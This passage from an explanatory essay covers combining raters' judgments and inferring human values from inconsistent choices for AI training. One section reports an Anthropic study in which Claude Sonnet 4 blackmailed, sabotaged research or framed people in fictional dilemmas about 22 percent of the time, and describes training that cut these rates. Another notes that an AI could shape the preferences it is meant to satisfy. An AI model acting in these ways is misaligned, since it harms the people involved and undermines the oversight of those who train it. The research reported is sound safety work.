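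In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) tried to make the second guess more independent of the first. They had 101 students guess the dates of 40 historical events. Half then had to assume their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, and guess again. The rest simply guessed again.

| Second guess averaged with the first | Average gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same person guesses again | 0.3 percentage points |
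| The same person argues against their first guess | 4.1 percentage points |
| Another student's guess | 7.1 percentage points |

About a quarter of the students who argued against themselves became less accurate. *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, a critique, found that the difference between the two groups disappears under measures of accuracy that don't depend on how often people repeat their first answer exactly. Students in the other group may have kept their first guess when they knew they couldn't improve on it. Telling people to argue against themselves may therefore add nothing to the benefit of guessing twice.

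These results suggest that a developer with money for 1,000 extra labels would do better to hire new raters than to ask the same ones again. This does not apply if the developer wants to learn what one particular user prefers, because then the differences between people are not errors.

### Scoring criteria separately

One person can also give several partly independent judgments of the same case by scoring separate criteria before reaching a verdict. Suppose a rater scores an AI answer for accuracy, clarity, tone and safety, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 marks. The error in the average of the four scores has a standard deviation of 5 marks. If the rater's first impression biases all four scores in the same way, most of that gain disappears.

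The psychologists in Yu and Kuncel's study assessed job candidates in this way, and an equally weighted sum of their scores predicted performance better than their overall verdicts did. But that improvement came from replacing the verdict with a formula, so it is not evidence that scoring the criteria first improves the verdict people then reach themselves.

Separate scores also make the choice of criteria more important. If the form has no score for whether an answer admits uncertainty, even careful raters will leave it out.

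### What happens when judges see each other's answers

Averaging works best when judges answer independently, but many rating systems show people what others have said. To test the effect, Simoiu and colleagues showed some participants other people's answers before they gave their own. Seeing the three most recent answers, or three answers from the most confident people, made little difference to the crowd's accuracy, but seeing the crowd's running consensus lowered it.

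Frey and van de Rijt, in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making*, counted how often the majority was right on a set of 25 questions. In every session except one, which was a tie, independent judges produced more correct majorities than judges who saw earlier answers. In one session, the majority of independent judges was right on 24 questions, compared with 17 for the other group.

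This damage is easy to miss because seeing other people's answers can make each person more accurate. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2015) examines a website where people forecast companies' earnings. The more public information users had viewed, the less weight they put on what they knew privately. Their own forecasts improved, but the average of everyone's forecasts got worse. According to Washington University in St. Louis, the research used data from 2,516 users and 730 firms and included experiments that randomly varied what users could see.

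Seeing the same forecast can make each person more accurate but the group's average less accurate. Suppose 100 forecasters have independent errors, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 each and 1 for their average. They then all see the same earlier forecast, which is independent of theirs and also has a typical error of 10, and each moves halfway towards it. Each person's typical error falls to about 7, because they are averaging two independent forecasts. But the typical error of the group's average rises to about 5, because every forecast now includes half of the same error.

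Group discussion has mixed effects for a similar reason. Simoiu and colleagues describe a study by Koriat in which discussion made people more accurate if they had started better than chance and less accurate if they had started worse.

### Weighting raters by reliability

A developer can give more weight to the answers of better raters. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate raters' reliability without knowing any of the right answers, using the example of doctors who had assessed the same patients. Their procedure starts with a provisional answer for each case, such as the majority verdict. It uses these answers to estimate how often each rater makes each kind of mistake, revises the answers based on those estimates, and repeats the two steps until the results settle.

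In the simplest case there are two equally common labels, and a rater is right with the same probability p whichever label is correct. That rater's vote then has the weight:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Suppose one rater is right 90 percent of the time and two others are right 60 percent of the time. Their weights are 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the best rater outvotes the other two combined. Following that rater gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for a simple majority. The method can also correct for one rater's peculiar habit. If someone calls far more messages offensive than the others do, their "offensive" label counts for less.

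The calculation assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose that three of five raters always prefer the more confident of two answers, which is the wrong choice 30 percent of the time. The other two check the facts and are each right 90 percent of the time, independently of everyone else. The three always form the majority, so the procedure starts by treating their choice as correct. It then estimates that they are right 100 percent of the time and that the careful raters are right only 66 percent of the time, which is how often each of them agrees with the three. The reweighted answers are still wrong in 30 percent of cases, and adding more cases would only increase the estimated probability that they are correct.

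### Overturning a wrong majority

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed a rule that can select a well-informed minority's answer over the majority's. They asked people for their own answer and a prediction of how others would answer. Their rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted.

One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is much better known. With made-up numbers, suppose 65 percent of people say yes and expect 80 percent of others to agree. The 35 percent who know the right answer also know how common the mistake is, and expect 70 percent of people to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is:

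0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 70% = 76.5%

"No" gets 35 percent of the answers, more than the predicted 23.5 percent, so the rule selects it even though 65 percent say yes. In tests on subjects such as state capitals, art prices and skin lesions, the rule made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

The rule needs some people who know the right answer and realise that others don't. It can also go wrong when most people underestimate how common a false belief is. Suppose 10 percent of people believe a conspiracy theory and correctly guess that 10 percent do, while everyone else guesses 2 percent. The average prediction is 2.8 percent, which is below the actual 10 percent, so the theory is surprisingly popular and the rule selects it.

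In AI training, the rule might help with answers that sound good but contain a mistake, because a rater who spots the mistake may also expect others to miss it. It is less likely to help with framing effects. In the disease problem, for example, the people swayed by the "lives saved" wording are not usually a misinformed majority whose mistake an expert minority expects.

More complex ways of combining answers aren't always worth the extra effort. Reviewing earlier research, Simoiu and colleagues note that medians and majority votes often do about as well.

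### Training people out of a bias

Developers could train raters to avoid the error instead of correcting their answers afterwards. Herzog and Hertwig describe "consider the opposite" techniques, in which people think of reasons their judgment might be wrong. Related methods can reduce overconfidence. Soll and Klayman (2004) asked people to estimate dates, such as the year of Oscar Wilde's birth, by giving a range. The ranges were better calibrated when people first gave a year they were 90 percent sure the event came after, and then, separately, a year they were 90 percent sure it came before.

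Advising people in general terms to reflect can fail, as it did with the philosophers who had to consider other ways of describing their dilemmas. Training that improves judgments may not reduce bias. In the intelligence tournaments, training helped forecasters mainly by reducing noise. Training against a particular bias, like penalizing sycophancy, requires someone to have noticed the problem first.

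### Showing people their own contradictions

The lottery experiments on cycles left open whether people would stand by a cyclic preference after seeing it. Some economists have since asked them.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people, mostly students, which principles they wanted their choices to follow. One was transitivity, and anyone who picked it agreed that, if they chose A over B and B over C, the experimenters might give them A rather than C without asking. People accepted each of six standard principles about 85 percent of the time. They then chose between lotteries designed to make them break these principles, and those who had accepted a principle broke it about as often as those who had not.

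Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people each principle they had accepted next to the choices that broke it. People could change their choices, drop the principle, do both or leave everything as it was. To measure how readily people would go along with a rule, they also included the opposite of each principle, such as a rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. Few people accepted these opposite rules, but those who did went through the same steps.

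| Response to a violation | All six principles | Transitivity alone | Opposite rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit | 47% | 66% | 20% |
| Dropped the principle | 13% | 5% | 35% |
| Left the contradiction | 37% | 17% | 33% |
| Made other changes | 3% | 12% | 11% |
| Number of violations | 468 | 41 | 124 |

The 20 percent in the last column changed their choices to fit a rule that makes little sense, so some of the 47 percent may also have deferred to the rule on the screen. In a follow-up online experiment with a different principle, people who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the principle, while high scorers did each about equally often.

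Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data so that people with many violations did not count for more than others. They found that people were significantly more likely to change their choices to fit a principle than to fit its opposite for only two of the six principles. These were transitivity and the principle that someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A when C is unavailable.

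Bayle and colleagues then tested this second principle on 451 new participants online. On average, people corrected 21 percent of their violations of the principle and 7 percent of their violations of its opposite. The difference was significant, but the correction rate in the original laboratory data was about 71 percent by the same measure. Half of the online participants had also accepted the opposite rule, so many of them may not have understood the rules or paid much attention. Developers who hire raters online should probably expect a correction rate closer to 21 percent than to 71 percent.

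In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) ran a longer procedure with 596 students, who made hypothetical retirement investments. The researchers showed students pairs of choices that should have matched and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. The 237 students who came back for a second session revised 46.0 percent of mismatched pairs to make them consistent. They changed only 1.9 percent of pairs that already matched, so the question alone did not make people change their answers.

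When students' choices formed a cycle, the researchers invited them to rank the options, and the students did so 72.9 percent of the time. This is the best evidence so far that most people don't stand by their cycles, although any ranking would have removed the cycle and this step had no comparison group. Before making any choices, 54 percent of the students said they could imagine having circular preferences.

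The average number of cycles per student fell from 1.1 to 0.1 during the first session but was back up to 0.8 when the students returned two to four weeks later. The second session reduced it to 0.2. Students seem to have corrected particular choices without learning to avoid cycles in new choices. A developer who wanted consistent training data would therefore have to keep showing raters their contradictions.

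Students also defended one kind of inconsistency, in which their choices sometimes depended on whether they had given up a safe option to reach the current decision. This was about as common at the end (14.2 percent of possible cases) as at the start (13.9 percent). It may be a preference rather than a mistake.

Revision makes a person's choices agree with each other, but it doesn't ensure that they're right. Someone who sees both versions of the disease problem could become consistent by choosing the sure program in both or the gamble in both. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that random error in students' choices fell by 70 percent, with no clear change in their average willingness to take risks. If the students shared a mistaken attitude to risk, revision probably left it in place.

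### When consistent judges produce a cycle

Correcting each rater's contradictions doesn't prevent Condorcet's voting paradox, in which consistent raters produce a cycle when their votes are combined. Suppose three doctors rank three AI answers to a patient's question. Answer A is cautious, B is detailed and C is brief.

| Doctor | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
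| Third | C | A | B |

Two of the three doctors prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, but no doctor has contradicted themselves or has anything to revise.

The answer that enters last then wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result. If the doctors vote on A and B first, A wins and then loses to C. If they start with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If they start with C and A, C wins and then loses to B.

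Averaging numerical scores always produces a ranking or a tie, but the result depends on how each doctor uses the scale. If the third doctor gives 10, 5 and 1 where the others give 7, 6 and 5, C wins with 21 points, against 17 for A and 14 for B, because the third doctor's scores are more extreme. The doctors could also agree on a rule, such as putting caution first when a mistake could be dangerous. That would settle the case openly, but it would overrule at least one of them.

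### Written principles and AI training

The trials above measured people's answers, and there is much less evidence on how these methods affect a model trained on those answers. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, nobody has tested how filtering out inconsistent raters affects such a model. Ferrara and colleagues' correction for raters' biases worked only on biases they had named in advance.

Training on written principles has had more direct tests. Anthropic, which develops Claude, trains its models partly on a constitution that describes how Claude should behave and why. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Anthropic researchers (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), compared ways to stop a model from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time on average.

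The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and resisted it, but this reduced the rate only to 15 percent. Choosing examples by their scores from the preference model used in RLHF worked even less well, which they attribute to that model's poor judgment of such situations. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

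A smaller set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice, worked better still. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it after comparing it with the relevant part of the constitution. Training on this set reduced the rate to about 1 percent with 3 million tokens, while it took about 85 million tokens to get the same result with examples that resembled the test. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19 percent.

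Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of these lowered the blackmail rate in one test from 65 to 19 percent. They conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone, and that using both seems to work best.

These results provide little evidence about human inconsistency. An AI wrote the demonstrations, so the experiments compare principles with an AI's examples rather than with human raters' verdicts. The misalignment rate also measures how often a model does something harmful, not whether it treats equivalent cases alike. A model that never blackmails anyone could still give different advice when a user describes the same choice in terms of deaths instead of lives saved.

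Written principles could make judgments more consistent by giving every case the same starting point, and people can read and dispute them more easily than thousands of separate verdicts. But someone still has to decide what a word such as "harmful" covers in each case, and AI judges' verdicts can change a lot with rewording, which suggests that a written standard doesn't settle this. If the people who wrote the principles shared a mistake, a model that followed the principles perfectly would repeat it consistently. A direct test would train one model on human verdicts and another on principles written by the same people, then give both models the same cases in several equivalent wordings.

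## Inferring what people value from inconsistent choices

The methods described so far copy people's judgments, sometimes after combining or correcting them. Another approach treats choices as evidence of what people want. It models how people err and uses that model to infer their values from their behaviour. If this worked, an AI could serve people's aims better than their own choices do, even where everyone makes the same mistake.

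Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to infer what people value from their choices. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores outcomes, and finds the behaviour that earns the most reward. The inverse method looks for the reward function that explains observed behaviour. Copying a driver's steering is useful only on similar roads, but knowing what the driver wants helps on other roads too. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work that used inferred rewards to guide self-driving vehicles in unfamiliar places.

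### The noisy-choice rule

Working backwards requires an assumption about how values lead to choices. The usual one is the noisy-choice rule:

P(a) ∝ exp(βU(a))

U(a) is how much the person values option a, and β is how reliably they choose what they value more. This β is unrelated to the one that stood for optimisation pressure. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the option they value most. With two options and β = 1, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry formula, which ordinary reward models already use to infer values.

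The rule handles occasional slips well, but it assumes that people choose what they value most more often than anything else. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. Suppose this person smokes on nine days out of ten. The rule then implies:

U(smoking) − U(not smoking) = ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) ÷ β ≈ 2.2 ÷ β

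Any positive value of β leads to the conclusion that the person wants to smoke. Changing β changes only the estimated strength of that preference, and another year of observation would only make the wrong conclusion more certain.

Evans and colleagues used a model that allows for temptation. In hyperbolic discounting, a person divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is how impatient they are. If k = 1 and delays are in days, they prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to them now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because those are worth about $3.44 and $3.23 to them now. So they plan to wait for the larger sum, then take the smaller one when the day comes.

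In one example from Evans and colleagues, a fictional diner eats at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian cafe once. The noisy-choice rule implies that the diner prefers donuts. But on the way to the cafe, the diner took a long detour around a donut shop, which makes sense for someone who prefers the cafe and expects to be tempted. Their model gave a 59 percent probability that the diner prefers the cafe, and 54 percent of 50 people who saw the same three trips agreed, which is close to an even split. The comparison tests only whether the model's inferences match people's, because a fictional diner has no real preference to check against.

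### Why behaviour alone fits any values

The temptation model works by allowing only a few kinds of error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without such limits. They describe a person as a reward function R, which represents their values, and a planner p, which turns values into behaviour π:

p(R) = π

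Suppose an AI knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. It still has to work out both p and R, and for any values at all there is some planner that leads from them to the observed behaviour. The smoker's behaviour, for example, fits all of these explanations:

| What the smoker values | How the smoker chooses |
|---|---|
| Smoking | Always takes the most valued option |
| Not smoking | Always takes the least valued option |
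| Nothing | Follows a habit, whatever the consequences |
| Health, and to a lesser extent pleasure | Gives too much weight to immediate rewards |

More observation can't help, because the AI already predicts the person perfectly.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work for inferring people's values from their behaviour. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying an explanation's planner to its values gives the person's behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than a full description of that behaviour. Three explanations add almost nothing to that description, and are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be: that the person values doing exactly what they do, that they value nothing, and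 that they always do what they value least.

For any sensible explanation of a person's choices, there is another that fits them equally well, in which the person has the opposite values and a planner that reverses them. Describing this second explanation takes little more than adding two minus signs to the first.

These results depend on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the right explanation is much more complex than the three simple ones. It would have to include, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Even if they are wrong, we still can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

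People often agree when they infer what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people tend to value and what counts as a mistake. These assumptions can't be learned from observation alone. The theorem therefore allows values to be inferred, but only with such assumptions built in.

### Where the assumptions could come from

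Psychology can supply some of them, as it did for the diner. Knowing how someone errs can even make their values easier to infer than a rational person's. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two prizes they want more, so their route doesn't show which they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the prize they prefer.

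An AI could also learn how people err by observing them on tasks with known goals, then use this knowledge to interpret their behaviour elsewhere. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 12 simulated people who moved around grids to reach rewards. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or random to some degree. A neural network learned how each one planned from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In another version, the network was given none of the rewards and learned them together with the planning. The researchers measured how much of the available reward an AI would earn by acting on the inferred rewards.

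| Method | Reward earned, average of all 12 | Reward earned, perfect planner | Moves predicted, perfect planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assume noisy choice | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn errors from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learn errors and rewards together, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learn errors and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

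The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. The network without a starting assumption predicted moves best but was almost useless for working out what anyone wanted. A developer who chose the method that best predicts behaviour would choose this one.

Learning people's errors did better on average than assuming the wrong kind. Shah and colleagues were still disappointed, because replacing the network with an exact planning calculation raised the score for the perfect planner from 86.9 to 98.1 percent. They concluded that the network's imprecision lowered scores more than learning the errors raised them. But the exact calculation had the right model of the perfect planner, and it averaged only 71.9 percent across all 12 planners.

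The method also assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes in different tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a very strong assumption. Someone's mistakes at chess, where the goal is known, may reveal little about their mistakes in deciding whether to smoke.

The obvious evidence on such questions is what people say about their own mistakes. The smoker says they want to quit, and in the choice-revision experiments many people corrected choices that broke their own principles. But statements are behaviour too, and a sceptic could dismiss them as more errors, so trusting them is a normative assumption, though a very reasonable one. They are also hard to use in practice because they are inconsistent as well. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that question order changes how people assess their own values, and that people are partly blind to their own biases.

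### How much harm a slightly wrong model does

No model of human error will be exactly right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that in the worst case a tiny error in the model can make the inferred values almost completely wrong. Their proof uses a hypothetical person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the AI observes. Real people's departures from the model are unlikely to coincide so closely with what the AI observes.

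They also prove a more encouraging result:

expected squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of behaviour

The model's error is the KL divergence between real and predicted choices, and c is larger when behaviour distinguishes more sharply between possible values. Halving the model's error halves the limit on the error in the values. This limit requires that once an option becomes less attractive as some value increases, it never becomes more attractive as that value increases further. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because they have come to like chocolate even more. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where this natural-sounding condition fails.

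They tested the idea on 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players often misjudged gravity and crashed too early. The AI had to infer where the landing pad was, and its estimate improved steadily as its model of the players became more accurate. But the pad's location was only one number. The theory also assumes that a correct model of a person would identify their values uniquely, which Armstrong and Mindermann deny.

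*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that the noisy-choice rule tolerates many kinds of error in its assumptions, unlike the assumption that people choose perfectly, which tolerates none. People also change as they gain experience, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier attempts to model human error assumed fixed behaviour.

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) applied a model of error to reward learning by giving each comparison its own β:

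β = logistic(k(θ − D))

D is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that a bias influenced the rater's choice. When D is well above the threshold θ, β falls towards 0 and the comparison hardly counts. The constant k sets how sharply β falls.

In one simulation, raters chose a biased answer over a correct one three times out of four. Training a model with the same β for every comparison enlarged the raters' error. The model gave the correct answer only about 2 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the raters. None of the four fixed values of β tested helped, for the same reason that changing β doesn't help the smoker. With a separate β for each comparison, the model was right 67.6 percent of the time, up from 42.4 percent before training.

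This worked only where the judge could recognise the bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected more than 85 percent of the time, the method improved accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four kinds where the judge was close to guessing, the gain was 1 point at most. The researchers had also supplied some correct answers, using 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge tended to get the direction wrong and reversing its scores there.

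The method also needs some raters to choose correctly. If there are three biased choices for every correct one, the correct answer gets the higher score only if the β for the correct choice is more than three times the β for the biased choices. If every rater chose the biased answer, no positive β would give the correct answer the higher score.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, show how a bias can be invisible to someone who only watches. Suppose a slot machine pays out 40 percent of the time, but a player remembers half of their losses as wins. The machine will seem to them to pay out 70 percent of the time, and they will behave exactly like an unbiased person playing a machine that does. An observer who sees only the player's choices can do no better than guess whether the player is biased, however long they watch.

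Confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe, may be easier to detect if the observer can intervene. In simulations, Biechy and colleagues replaced the results of one option with repeated failures. Unbiased players stopped choosing that option while biased players kept choosing it, and 16 to 27 rounds were enough to tell them apart reliably. The researchers consider this method far too disruptive for real users and say that developers should never fabricate outcomes. Detecting a bias also wouldn't establish what the person wants.

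### Whether there are consistent values to infer

All these methods assume that people have values which their errors hide. In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) argues that people often construct a preference when asked for it. If someone chooses one of two bets but puts a higher price on the other, it isn't clear in what sense they prefer either one.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden develop this objection in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). In an experiment they describe, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug first and said what they would sell it for. The median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers, though everyone would leave with either a mug or money. The gap looks irrational, but the data don't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Anyone modelling the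 error would have to assume which figure is wrong, although the model is supposed to infer this from the choices.

Some economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them, which Infante and colleagues call preference purification. In one proposal, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers conflict. The doctor would fit a model to those answers that includes an exaggerated fear of losses and distorted probabilities, remove both distortions, and follow the preferences that remain. An AI that uses a model of bias to infer people's values does the same thing.

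Infante and colleagues object that this assumes a rational agent inside each person, the picture that Irving and Askell warn against. They imagine Joe, who is more likely to take cream cake in a cafeteria when it is displayed prominently. Even if Joe had Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and perfect self-control, the cake's position might still affect his choice. If the display works by drawing his attention, his reasoning may contain no error to remove.

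On this view, there is no right answer for more data or a better model of error to uncover. An AI could also influence which preferences people construct. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a test of whether an AI satisfies people's preferences can't distinguish an AI that respects those preferences from one that shapes them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that alignment should stop treating preferences as basic.

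The objection is weaker where there is an outside standard. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for the same electricity has made a mistake. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification more generally. It argues that purification needs no inner agent because it can rest on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. That answers the psychological complaint, but it doesn't determine which price to use for the mug, since a student could value it consistently at either one.

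### What people would endorse after reflection

Idealised reflection doesn't require people to have consistent values already. The target is what a person would endorse after careful thought with full information, the reflective equilibrium that Irving and Askell proposed. A smoker who already rejects their own smoking is an easy case. But reflection may not always lead to the same conclusion.

The Allais paradox, which Infante and colleagues also discuss, shows how:

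| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2.5 million, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $2.5 million, otherwise nothing |

Many people take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. But the two choices differ only in an 89 percent chance of an outcome that both options share, which is $500,000 in the first choice and nothing in the second. Under expected utility theory, a shared outcome shouldn't affect the decision, so people can choose the safer option both times or the riskier one both times, but they shouldn't switch. Someone could also decide on reflection that certainty itself is worth a lower average payoff, and reject the theory.

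Armstrong and Mindermann describe a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to this problem. When the experimenters argued for one answer, some participants changed their minds. If the arguments a person hears first can determine what they conclude, "what they would endorse after reflection" may not refer to a single set of values. Whoever chose the arguments and their order would then partly choose the person's values.

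A cautious developer could rely only on conclusions that people reach by every reasonable route. Infante and colleagues describe a similar rule from the economists Bernheim and Rangel, who would respect a preference if it doesn't change with irrelevant circumstances and otherwise "live with whatever ambiguity remains". Infante and colleagues find this rule rather unhelpful. An AI adviser could explain the ambiguity and let the person decide, but an AI acting on its own would sometimes have to pick an answer.
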